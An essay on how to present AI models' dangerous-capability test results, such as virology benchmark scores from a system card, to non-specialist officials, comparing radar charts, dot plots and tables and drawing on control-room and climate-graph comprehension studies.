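Developers usually run several tests for one kind of danger, and someone then has to interpret the combined results, which are called the model's capability profile. Some displays merge a profile into a single shape. Experiments suggest that this helps people notice quickly that something is abnormal, but merging also makes it harder to tell which result is abnormal and to classify results near a boundary. For an official with a handful of scores and a few minutes to read them, a table or a set of dots is probably better.

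### Three biology scores and no rule

For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports scores of 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, which test the steps of acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On multiple-choice virology questions with images, the model scored 0.47, against a benchmark of 0.221, the experts' average. Opus 4.8 therefore passed two of the three benchmarks and narrowly missed the other.

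The meaning of that result depends on how the tests are combined. The model has reached the level of concern if crossing one benchmark is enough, but not if it has to cross all three. A weighted average would let the strong result on the questions make up for the near miss on the first task. Averaging makes sense if the tests measure the same ability, but not if an attacker needs a model that can do every step.

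The choice of rule also affects how often a developer is wrong. Suppose each test has an independent 5% chance of putting a harmless model above its benchmark. A developer that reacts to any crossing will raise a false alarm 14% of the time with three tests (1 − 0.95³) and 40% of the time with ten. If each test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, a developer that waits for all three tests to agree will catch it only 51% of the time (0.8³). Errors on tests of related skills tend to be correlated, so the real figures would be less extreme. But readers who don't know the rule can't tell whether the developer was more willing to risk a false alarm or a missed danger.

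The units differ too. On a test of RNA design, Opus 4.8's best sequences scored 10.06, which isn't a proportion. A related score, which measures how well the model's predictions match the correct ranking of sequences, was −0.029 for the top sequences. On a test of predictions about altered virus shells, random guessing would score about 0.5 rather than 0.

Anthropic weighed the evidence without reducing it to one number, and judged Opus 4.8's "overall capability profile" comparable to or somewhat worse than Mythos Preview's. On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven.

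### What a polygon's area measures

A radar chart gives each test its own axis, running out from a shared centre, and joins the scores with lines to form a polygon. *On Defining Chart Types Boundaries* (2026) points out that the angles between the axes have no meaning. But the polygon's area depends on those angles, and filling the polygon encourages readers to compare areas.

With three axes spaced evenly, a polygon with scores a, b and c has the area

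(√3 / 4) × (ab + bc + ca)

The sum in the second bracket is 1.466 for Opus 4.8's scores of 0.77, 0.89 and 0.47, and 0.994 for the benchmarks of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.221. The model's polygon therefore has 1.47 times the area of the benchmark polygon.

A designer could reasonably divide each score by its benchmark first, so that the axes share a meaning. The scores become 0.96, 1.11 and 2.13, and the benchmarks all become 1. The model's polygon then has 1.83 times the area of the benchmark polygon, so the model looks 83% over the benchmarks instead of 47%, even though the results haven't changed.

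Neither figure corresponds to a sensible rule. If Opus 4.8 had scored 0.79 on the second long task, it would have missed two of the three benchmarks, but its scaled polygon would still have had 1.70 times the area of the benchmark polygon. Area also exaggerates changes that affect every score, because it grows with the square of length. A model that beat every benchmark by 10% would have a polygon 21% larger than the benchmark polygon.

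With three axes, the order doesn't affect the polygon's area, since each axis is next to both of the others. The order matters with four axes because the area is half of ab + bc + cd + da, which multiplies only neighbouring scores. If a model's scores are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, in that order round the chart, its polygon has an area of 0.72. If the designer swaps two axes so that the order is 1, 0.2, 1 and 0.2, the area falls to 0.40, which makes the first polygon 1.8 times as large as the second for the same model.

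Swapping axes can change which model looks more capable. A model that scored 0.55 on all four tests would have an area of 0.605 in any order, so it would look weaker than the uneven model in the first arrangement and stronger in the second. Feldman warned that such reversals can also affect comparisons of the same subject over time. A developer could make a new model look more or less dangerous than the last one by rearranging the tests. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* gives further arguments against using the area as an overall score.

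Anthropic's fourth test for known biological weapons, on evading DNA screening, shows how badly a radar chart could mislead. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview scored zero mainly because the grading script penalised a reasonable approach to the task. If a designer added this test to a chart of the other three, plotting the share of pathogens for which each model succeeded, Opus 4.8's polygon would be between 1.5 and 1.9 times as large as Mythos Preview's, depending on the order of the axes. Yet Mythos Preview scored higher on the other three tests. In a table, a reader would at least see the lone zero and might ask about it.

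### Radar charts against other displays

Radar charts have performed poorly in most experiments on reading several measures. *Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) compared three circular designs for displaying composite indicators, which combine several statistics into a measure of something broad, such as national wellbeing. The designs were radar charts, the flower charts of the OECD's Better Life Index, and circle charts, all shown as small multiples (sets of small charts in the same format). Radar charts were the least effective and the least popular. Participants strongly preferred flower charts, although neither flower charts nor circle charts did better on every task.

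The team's second experiment, *Static vs. dynamic time mapping in radial composite indicator visualization* (2016), tested ways of showing change over time. According to the University of Haifa's summary of the project, radar charts again did worse than flower charts in both static and dynamic displays. Static displays were more effective overall, but dynamic ones were sometimes better for important tasks, and people enjoyed them. The overall advantage of static displays is a mild reason to show successive models in a single static chart instead of an animation.

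The radar chart's poor results are unexpected under the Cleveland and McGill ranking, because each score is shown as a position on an axis, which should be one of the easier things to judge. The circular layout may be the cause. *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022) compared ordinary charts with circular ones, including bar charts bent round a centre. The participants came from three fields, including business, and in every group average accuracy was lower with the circular charts, by between 7.5% and 13.7%.

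Circular charts can mislead readers even without the polygon. Significance's *Off the radar* prefers several alternatives, including columns that radiate from the centre, but warns that an even number of categories can lead readers to compare whichever two are opposite each other. On a capability chart, that could suggest a link between, say, virology and cyberattacks just because of where they are placed.

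The results look different when people have to choose between options instead of reading values. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, asked people to pick holiday packages that differed in several ways. Participants used one of three kinds of display:

- parallel coordinates, in which each package is a line crossing a row of upright axes
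- a scatterplot matrix, which has a small scatterplot for each pair of attributes
- a table-like layout

The researchers first gave participants simpler tasks to check that they understood the display. They then measured how well each choice matched the participant's stated preferences. The three displays were comparable on most measures, but participants decided faster with the table.

*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* found that people picked the best option about equally accurately with scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, radar charts and heat maps. They did better with fewer options to choose from and fewer dimensions to consider.

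These findings are less contradictory than they look. Someone who slightly misreads a value will often still choose the best holiday package, because it may be well ahead of the others. The experiments' measures may also be too crude to detect small differences, and Dimara and colleagues called for more sensitive ones. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* proposes instead testing how well people understand the trade-offs between goals, on the theory that better understanding leads to more sensible decisions.

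Choosing a holiday also differs from a threshold decision because holidaymakers can decide from their own preferences how much a sea view is worth. An official usually doesn't know how much weight to give a virology score relative to a DNA design score, and no display can provide that weight.

The effect of the number of dimensions may be the most useful finding for developers. It agrees with the memory experiment by McColeman and colleagues, in which the number of marks mattered far more than the encoding. A developer that has ten biology tests but bases its verdict on only four would probably help readers more by moving the other six to an appendix than by finding a better chart for all ten.

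### When an integrated display should help

The best argument for merging results into one shape comes from aviation and control-room research. In *Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) argued that displays used for the same task or mental operation should be perceptually close. Designers can do this by placing them side by side, giving them the same colour or making them parts of one object. In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, Andre and Wickens (1989) applied the principle to judging whether an aircraft is about to stall, for which a pilot must combine several readings.

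By the same principle, separate displays should work better when people need one reading by itself, because the rest of the object gets in the way. A capability profile requires both kinds of judgement, since an official may want to know whether the model is dangerous overall and also which test is the cause for concern.

An object can help partly because its parts may produce an emergent feature, a visual cue that none of them has alone. Four scores plotted as a polygon have a shape, and a reader can learn that a certain shape means trouble. But the feature has to match what the reader is trying to find out. If two profiles require the same response but have very different shapes, the shape is a distraction.

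Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, tested this with a task that resembles a threshold decision. They trained 20 people to sort readings from an imaginary system into four states. Each state was a combination of ranges for four variables, so participants had to consider the values together. Some saw the values as digits and others as a polygon. The next day, they had to respond within their own average response time from training, or within half or a quarter of it.

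| Time allowed | Correct with digits | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (training) | 98% | 93% |
| Full average time | 90% | 81% |
| Half | 88% | 80% |
| A quarter | 58% | 73% |

People using the polygon were more accurate than people using digits only under severe time pressure. With no time limit, the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. The polygon users were also much faster in training, averaging 1.8 seconds against 3.7, so at the tightest limit the digit users had longer to look and still did worse.

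People using the polygon made more mistakes when the values lay near the boundary between two states, at every time limit. People reading digits stayed accurate near the boundaries until they had only a quarter of their usual time. In an earlier experiment by Coury and colleagues, people also responded faster to the polygon than to digits when the values pointed clearly to one state, but more slowly when they didn't.

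That is discouraging for threshold charts, because readers need little help with a score far from its benchmark. A score close to its benchmark, such as Opus 4.8's 0.77 against 0.80, needs careful reading, and a board has minutes or hours for that rather than one second. The participants were young people from a university population, working on an artificial task with known right answers, so the exact percentages won't carry over. The pattern probably will, because digits show a small difference explicitly, while a polygon shows it only as a slight change in outline.

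### Polygons in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers tried integrated displays where the stakes were much higher. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* traces them to the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Inquiries found that operators needed better ways to interact with the systems they controlled. One result was the safety parameter display system, a screen that gives an overview of the most important readings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* says it is meant to help staff judge whether the plant is safe and whether they need to act to protect the reactor core.

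Some of these screens used a polygon. In *Generating an integrated graphic display of the safety status*, Cooper, Easter and colleagues (1987) patented a version in which each corner represents one reading. They scaled the axes so that the polygon is regular when every reading equals its reference value, which can change with the plant's operating conditions. When a reading departs from its reference, the polygon becomes lopsided.

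Petersen, Smith and colleagues (1982), in *An Empirical Examination of Evaluation Methods for Computer Generated Displays*, compared a nine-sided "star" of this type with two other displays. One showed each reading as a bar extending left or right from its normal value, and the other showed nine separate meters. All three displays had the same nine readings, with numbers that changed colour when a reading was abnormal.

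The best display depended on the task. In the first experiment, five reactor operators and five engineers saw each display for a few hundredths of a second or less and said whether anything was abnormal. They did better with the star and the bars than with the meters. In a second version with 18 current and former operators, the star was also significantly better than the bars. But when operators had to mark the location of every abnormal reading after seeing the display for three-quarters of a second, the meters were best. In the last experiment, operators heard the name of a reading and reported its status, and the three displays didn't differ significantly.

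These results fit the proximity compatibility principle quite well. The single object helped people notice that something was wrong, which is a judgement about all the readings together, while separate meters helped when they had to examine the readings individually to find the abnormal ones. The engineers also did as well as the operators in the first experiment, although they had no training in what the readings meant. Officials without technical training might therefore notice an odd profile as easily as specialists.

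But a capability profile would lose much of what made the star quick to read. In a reactor display, the regular polygon represents the normal state, so any dent or spike is a warning. If a developer scaled each axis of a radar chart to its alert level, a model would produce a regular polygon whether it scored at half of every alert level, exactly at every level, or at double. Readers would have to judge the polygon's size instead of its regularity, and a lopsided shape might just mean that the model was better at one subject than another.

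Faster judgements in the laboratory didn't necessarily lead to better operation of a plant, either. In *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays* (Blackman and Gilmore, 1984), 20 operators dealt with six simulated emergencies, such as a stuck valve or the loss of the pumps that cool the reactor. All five groups of operators used a computerised control panel, and four also had a safety display in the form of a star, bars, meters or a map of pressure and temperature.

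The operators with only the panel did best. Blackman and Gilmore urged caution about this result because their panel, unlike the control rooms of the time, already put all the important readings on one well-organised screen. The groups were also tiny, with about four people each if they were equal in size. Operators with the extra display may have lost time switching between screens, or may not have been familiar enough with it. Still, a developer that adds a radar chart above a clear table of results shouldn't assume the chart is harmless.

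Westinghouse, which built such systems, also tested two prototypes with crews in simulated accidents. According to the company's account, relayed in *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170* (Dick, 1983), the circular display helped crews notice the start of a problem, but they used it less because they weren't familiar with it. They relied most on a screen that summarised the plant's status. The company didn't statistically compare crews with and without the panels, so the tests can't show whether the panels improved performance overall.

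The account suggests that the polygon was designed for the wrong problem. Crews had little trouble detecting the first failure, but they struggled with later failures and their own mistakes because they got poor feedback on whether their actions had worked. Safety officials may be in a similar position. A developer will normally tell a board if a model has become much more capable, so the board may have more use for a display of how well the safeguards are working, with results before and after each change.

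The rival prototype had plots of how readings had changed over time, but operators rarely used them and looked at the latest number instead. Slow updates and logarithmic scales were part of the reason. The logarithmic scales hid peaks, troughs and rates of change even from trained staff.

### Dots scaled to each benchmark

The main alternative to a polygon is a dot plot with one row per test. If the designer divides every score by its benchmark, a single line at 1 marks the benchmark for every row. Opus 4.8's dots would be at 0.96, 1.11 and 2.13, and the reader would only need to see which were past the line. Neither the order of the rows nor the other scores would affect a dot's horizontal position. This display should work well because people make few mistakes in simple above-or-below judgements, but that is an inference from experiments on other charts.

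However, the scaling makes the questions with images look like the most alarming result by far, even though the model got fewer than half of them right. The dot is far to the right because the experts did poorly. The scale also has a different maximum for each test. A perfect score on a long virology task would reach only 1.25 (1 / 0.80), compared with 4.52 on the questions with images, so no model could appear as far past the benchmark on that task as Opus 4.8 already does on the questions.

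A designer could also reasonably scale the scores to show how much of the gap between the benchmark and a perfect score the model has closed, but this gives the opposite impression from dividing by the benchmark.

| Test | Score | Benchmark | Score divided by benchmark | Share of the distance to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Below benchmark |
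| Long virology task 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 45% |
| Questions with images | 0.47 | 0.221 | 2.13 | 32% |

The questions are furthest past their benchmark under the first method, but the second long task is furthest past its benchmark under the second method. Both methods put every score on the correct side of the line, so readers can trust either one to show which side a score is on. Comparing distances across rows is justified only if the developer can explain why one method reflects danger better than the other.

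One extreme result can also make it harder to see the gap between another result and the line. On a ten-centimetre axis that runs from 0 to 2.5 to fit the highest dot, the score of 0.77 would be 1.5 millimetres short of the line. On its own axis from 0 to 1, the gap would be 3 millimetres.

Error bars need the same scaling as the scores. If both kinds of test had a margin of error of 0.06, scaling would change it to 0.075 for the long tasks and 0.27 for the questions, so the question scores would look much less certain. Changing a benchmark would also move the dots. If a new group of experts averaged 0.30 on the questions, the model's dot would fall from 2.13 to 1.57, and a reader comparing two system cards might think that the new model was less capable.

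Some results don't fit on the scale. The benchmarks for the DNA test are rules, not scores, so Anthropic would have to show a yes or no instead. Dividing by a benchmark also makes no sense for a score that can be zero or negative. The RNA test has two benchmarks for each score, the 75th percentile of human participants and the best human, so one line at 1 could represent only one of them.

Small multiples avoid most of these problems by giving each test a panel with its own units and threshold line. Readers can then see the raw score and which side of the line it is on. Distances are harder to compare across panels, but that may be an advantage because they rarely mean the same thing. For a dozen tests and several models, a heat map takes up less space, but each cell should also contain the number.

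For three or four tests, the simplest good design is probably a table of scores and benchmarks with a scaled dot at the end of each row. Readers could find in the numbers what the scaling hides, and the dots would make it easy to see which scores cross their benchmarks. The developer should also state its rule for combining the tests above the table and group the tests that the rule combines. If a model would have to pass both long virology tasks to cause concern, for instance, those two rows should share a heading and a single answer. Opus 4.8 would get a "no" for the pair, despite its score of 0.89.

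## Studies of officials and other non-specialist readers

Most people in the experiments so far were students, online workers or patients. Researchers have also tested officials, mainly on graphs about climate change. Officials made much the same mistakes as other readers and often felt sure of their answers. The most serious mistakes came from misunderstanding what a bar's height or a line stood for, and had little to do with judging the height or reading a value from the line.

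### When a higher bar means less danger

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, summarises climate science for governments. Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (*When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, 2020) tested two IPCC graphs on 110 people from 54 countries, 67 of whom worked for governmental bodies and 43 for non-governmental organisations. They also tested 33 junior German diplomats. All participants could look at the graph while answering.

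One graph showed health risks, and higher values meant worse effects. The other showed how often extreme heat would occur in each region, but lower bars meant more frequent heat, as on a chart of the years between heatwaves. Each question had four possible answers. Of the 110 climate decision-makers, 76% answered correctly about the health graph, but only 41% about the heat graph. The diplomats scored 85% and 46%.

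Most of the participants who answered wrongly made the same mistake. 59 of the 143 participants chose northern Europe when asked which region would have extreme heat most often, although it would have it least often. Northern Europe had the highest bars on the chart. It drew about 70% of the wrong answers, whereas random mistakes would have split evenly among three regions. A board might not catch such an error by discussing the chart, because most of the members who misread it would agree with one another.

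Asking members how sure they are wouldn't help much either. Of the climate decision-makers who were completely certain about the heat graph, only half were right, compared with about 80% for the health graph. Across the whole group, confidence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the heat graph (r = 0.06) and weakly correlated with it on the health graph (r = 0.22).

The heat graph was also more complicated, with nonlinear axes and unclear labels, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the poorer results were due to the upside-down bars. Later experiments with 690 climate decision-makers from more than 50 countries tested changes to the design of graphs. The German research institute IWM summarises them in *Improving decision-makers' understanding of figures in IPCC reports*. Comprehension improved when the direction of a graph matched its meaning, and when each graph had a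 single main message. A single message also made people more aware of whether they had understood. Guiding readers towards the right inference had no clear effect, which is a reason to test explanatory labels on threshold charts before relying on them. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the improvements may have been modest.

AI developers can easily create the same problem. A higher score on a virology test means more danger, but a higher rate of refusing harmful requests means less. If both appear in one system card, a bar above the alert line is a bad sign on one chart and a good sign on the other. An official could correctly see that a bar is above the line and still draw the wrong conclusion. Plotting the share of harmful requests that the model answered, instead of the share it refused, would make higher mean worse on both charts. Following the Cleveland and McGill ranking can't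 prevent this mistake, since the upside-down bars were no harder to judge by position than ordinary ones.

### Officials compared with students

An earlier study, *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* (Fischer, Schütte and colleagues, 2018), tested 58 people at the UN's 2016 climate conference in Marrakesh, including politicians, officials, diplomats and academics, and 82 people in a university mathematics lecture. Both groups answered the same questions about three IPCC graphs. The attendees averaged 33% correct and the students 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did poorly even though the attendees probably knew more about climate change and the students did much better on two questions testing numeracy (84% against 48%).

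The hardest graph had a logarithmic axis on which cost-effectiveness fell from left to right. Only 26% of the attendees correctly said which of two health measures was more cost-effective, whereas about half would have been right by guessing. When asked how many times more cost-effective it was, they most often answered 2. The correct answer was 10,000, although the researchers also accepted 1,000. An answer of 2 roughly matches the distances on the page if the axis is read as linear, so the attendees seem to have made the same mistake as the ecologists and members of the public who misread logarithmic charts.

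The groups did differ in how well they knew when they were wrong. Students who were more confident tended to be more accurate (r = 0.29), but this wasn't clearly true of the attendees (r = 0.10). On average, the attendees' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the students. Experiments on students may therefore give a fair estimate of how many mistakes officials make but overestimate how often officials notice them, though this conclusion rests on one small pilot study.

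Both studies may understate real error rates because their participants were volunteers. In the 2020 study, the researchers sent 1,036 invitations to climate decision-makers, and 110 people finished the survey. Fischer and colleagues suspect that these people were more motivated than those who ignored the email, and perhaps better at interpreting climate information.

### Reading the values but not the uncertainty

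A reader can read every number on a graph correctly and still misunderstand what the graph shows. For *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) interviewed 43 people for about 50 minutes each about an IPCC graph of global temperature up to 2100. The interviewees included Swiss members of parliament, government administrators, lobbyists, journalists, academics and three climate scientists. The graph has a coloured line for each of several scenarios, with shading around the lines. The gaps between most of the lines depend on how societies develop and how much they emit, while the shading reflects disagreement between climate models.

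None of the 40 people who weren't climate scientists could clearly separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Many thought each line was a different model, and they attributed all of the wide spread to the modelling, overlooking the part that depends on human choices. One Swiss MP concluded that it would be "impossible to model the climate with any level of accuracy". That is nearly the opposite of the intended message for a politician, that much of the outcome depends on policy.

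These readers did well on the tasks that graphical perception research usually measures, averaging 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 for skills such as reading a temperature off a line. But comprehension averaged 0.29 across all 43 interviewees. Decision-makers knew more about climate change than the academics did, but they also understood the graph poorly. The researchers tested only one version of one graph and scored the answers themselves, although someone else checked the scoring.

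Risk reports also mix uncertainty with the effects of choices. A model's score varies by chance between runs, but it also depends on whether the developer's safeguards are on and how much computing power an attacker can afford. If a developer drew a single band for all of this variation, an official might conclude that the test was unreliable, even if most of the spread came from the safeguards. It would be safer to show results with and without safeguards in separate panels, each with error bars, and to explain in words why they differ.

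The interviewees trusted the data even though they understood it poorly. Several trusted it mainly because, as one professor put it, "it looks scientific". *Defogging Climate Change Communication* warns of the opposite reaction, citing research that links poor comprehension of a graph to the impression that its evidence is weak. A confusing threshold chart could therefore make a board too trusting or too sceptical, for reasons largely unrelated to what the evidence shows.

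### Who can use a graph

Researchers measure graph literacy by asking people questions about charts and scoring their answers. Fischer and colleagues describe two studies by Okan, Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and others on how people with low graph literacy misread graphs. These readers rely more on a graph's shape, assuming that higher means more and steeper means faster even when the labels show otherwise. One of the studies tracked eye movements and found that these readers were also less likely to look at the text they needed to interpret the graph correctly.

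People with high graph literacy can therefore learn more from an unconventional chart, while a chart whose shape matches its meaning should help other readers most. But high graph literacy doesn't prevent every error, since the within-the-bar bias was strongest among the people who read graphs best.

There is little evidence about how graph-literate officials are. The conference study measured graph literacy with only two questions. Attendees averaged 38% and students 47%, and the scores were not related to how well people understood the IPCC graphs, though a two-question test may be too crude to detect a relationship. The 2020 study also used single questions, and the researchers decided not to report the results.

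A developer can't tell from a board member's qualifications how well they read graphs. About 85% of the 110 climate decision-makers in the 2020 study had a master's degree or a doctorate, but most of them misread the heat graph. It makes more sense to assume that some readers will look only at a graph's shape, and to put any essential words right beside the threshold line.

### What officials like and what they understand

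Asking officials which chart they prefer is easier than testing them, but it doesn't measure how well they read the charts. *Tailoring the visual communication of climate projections for local adaptation practitioners* (Lorenz, Dessai and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 162 people in local government, 99 in the UK and 63 in Germany. Everyone answered questions about four graphs of projected summer temperatures. The scatter plot contained the same information as the pictograph, and the histogram contained the same information as the bubble plot.

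| Graph | Correct answers, UK | Correct answers, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter plot | 88% | 70% |
| Pictograph | 49% | 62% |
| Histogram | 90% | 79% |
| Bubble plot | 88% | 80% |

Two of the three questions about the scatter plot and the pictograph asked how many climate models projected a change below zero or above 3°C. These questions are quite close to above-or-below judgements, with some counting added. British staff did far better with the scatter plot, as the Cleveland and McGill ranking might suggest, but German staff's scores for the two graphs didn't differ significantly. The histogram had no significant advantage over the bubble plot in either country. But everyone saw the bubble plot last, after answering the same questions about the histogram, so practice may have raised the bubble plot scores.

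On the scatter plot, the two groups of officials were 18 points apart, despite having similar jobs and seeing the same data. The conference attendees and the mathematics students were only 5 points apart. A developer that tests a chart on officials in one country shouldn't assume it will work equally well in another.

Participants also chose the graph they found easiest, the one they would use for a planning decision and the one they would show to colleagues. They tended to use the graph they found easiest. But Lorenz and colleagues found no consistent link between these choices and how well people understood each graph. The histogram was popular largely because it was familiar.

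Satisfaction ratings are also a weak guide to whether readers understand a chart. In the 2020 study, people who felt surer of their answers were more satisfied with the IPCC graphs, but on the heat graph confidence was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. A developer that picks the chart officials rate highest might therefore pick one that they feel sure about but misread.

Readers may also prefer a chart with less evidence in it. The temperature graph had grey bars at the side showing the likely range of warming for each scenario. All the decision-makers and communication experts whom McMahon and colleagues interviewed wanted to remove them. The climate scientists thought the bars were highly relevant to policy because they contained the full expert assessment. The decision-makers had a point, since they couldn't use bars they couldn't interpret. But if a company let its board choose what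 to cut from a chart, the board might remove the error bars first.

Preferences still matter because a busy official may skip a chart that looks unpleasant. A developer could first test how accurately people read several designs, then let officials choose among those that passed.

### Short cards for AI systems

The closest evidence about AI comes from tests of whole documents. In the *Impact Assessment Card* trial, 235 people (65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public) each wrote two emails arguing for or against an AI system, such as facial recognition at a supermarket checkout. They used a short card for one system and a full report for the other. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

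Emails based on the card averaged 3.33, compared with 2.12 for those based on the report. Compliance experts, whose work is most similar to approving a risk assessment, scored 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report. They also finished in about seven and a half minutes with the card, instead of ten.

Emails scored higher if they were specific and clearly argued, made a recommendation, and covered risks and mitigations. The ratings didn't measure whether the writer had reached the right decision. The card listed risks and mitigations side by side, so people could have scored well by following its structure. It also differed from the report in length, wording and layout, so it is impossible to tell what caused the improvement. The trial didn't compare visual encodings or ask anyone to judge a score against a capability threshold. The trial is good evidence that a short document can help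 people write a better case, but weak evidence about threshold charts.

The trial also shows that preferences can understate a benefit. Only 58% of the developers and compliance experts preferred the card, although the average quality of their emails rose by well over a point. Some thought it left out too much. Their suspicion of short documents may be common. The paper cites research in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less.

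In the Evaluation Cards interviews, all five policy interviewees spoke of the need for clear takeaways. This is weaker evidence than the unanimity suggests, because the group was small, three of the five also had technical roles, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. Reuel and colleagues responded with a plain-language summary view that gives, for each benchmark, what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Where a developer hasn't reported its test settings, the summary includes a sentence saying so.

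The summary deliberately gives no grade or pass mark. Reuel and colleagues argue that whether a score is safe enough depends on the law and on how people will use the model. That is reasonable for a tool that covers thousands of models, but an official deciding about one model still needs someone to make that judgement.

### A verdict or the scores

A developer could give a non-specialist reader a plain verdict, for example that the model hasn't reached the threshold for biological weapons. The case for this is strong because an official can't work out the verdict from benchmark scores alone. Text may also be better than a chart for explaining how several factors combine. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* cites an experiment in which people understood a system's behaviour better from a text that spelled out how its parts interact than from a line graph of the same information. In *AI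 Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace propose short, plain-language documents for policymakers, which companies would adopt voluntarily.

However, the developer writes the verdict and usually gains from a favourable one. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) warn of "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a disclosure rule with incomplete or selectively positive information. Brooks and colleagues describe a case in which the documentation for a widely downloaded AI model said that users could filter its training data to extract a "safe" subset. It didn't mention that the filter had caught only four of the 12 harmful items in a check of 3,000. Twelve cases aren't many, but anyone who knew the result would have trusted the word "safe" much less.

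A rough calculation shows how a developer's interest in the result changes the value of its verdict. Suppose 10 of 100 models have reached a dangerous threshold. A neutral assessor correctly flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A developer reluctant to flag its own models correctly flags only 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| Verdict | Chance the model is dangerous, neutral assessor | Chance the model is dangerous, reluctant developer |
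|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Above the threshold | 64% | 69% |

The reluctant developer's reassurance still lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 6.4%, but that is almost three times the risk that remains after the neutral assessor's reassurance. The developer's warnings are slightly more credible than the assessor's. By this logic, an official should find OpenAI's statement that Astra reached its Critical level easier to believe than a company's statement that a model fell short. But a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, so developers aren't always reluctant to give one.

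Publishing scores limits what a developer can claim only if someone can check them. Developers can also choose flattering scores as easily as flattering words. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 50,000 published results from AI benchmarks of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. More than 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one source. For the 180 combinations with results from both the developer and an outside organisation, the outside organisations reported about 17% of these settings on average, and the developers reported none.

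Most officials will never repeat a test. They benefit from published scores indirectly, because outside evaluators, legislative staff and rival companies can look for problems and report any they find. So the scores and settings need to be public and complete, but they don't all need to be on the page the official reads.

That page could begin with the verdict and name who reached it. The developer could then show the one or two results that mattered most, each with its threshold line, and state what result would have changed the decision. If an outside evaluator has reached its own verdict, that verdict should appear beside the developer's in the same size type. An official with five minutes could then see whether the two agree, which is easier than interpreting any of the charts.
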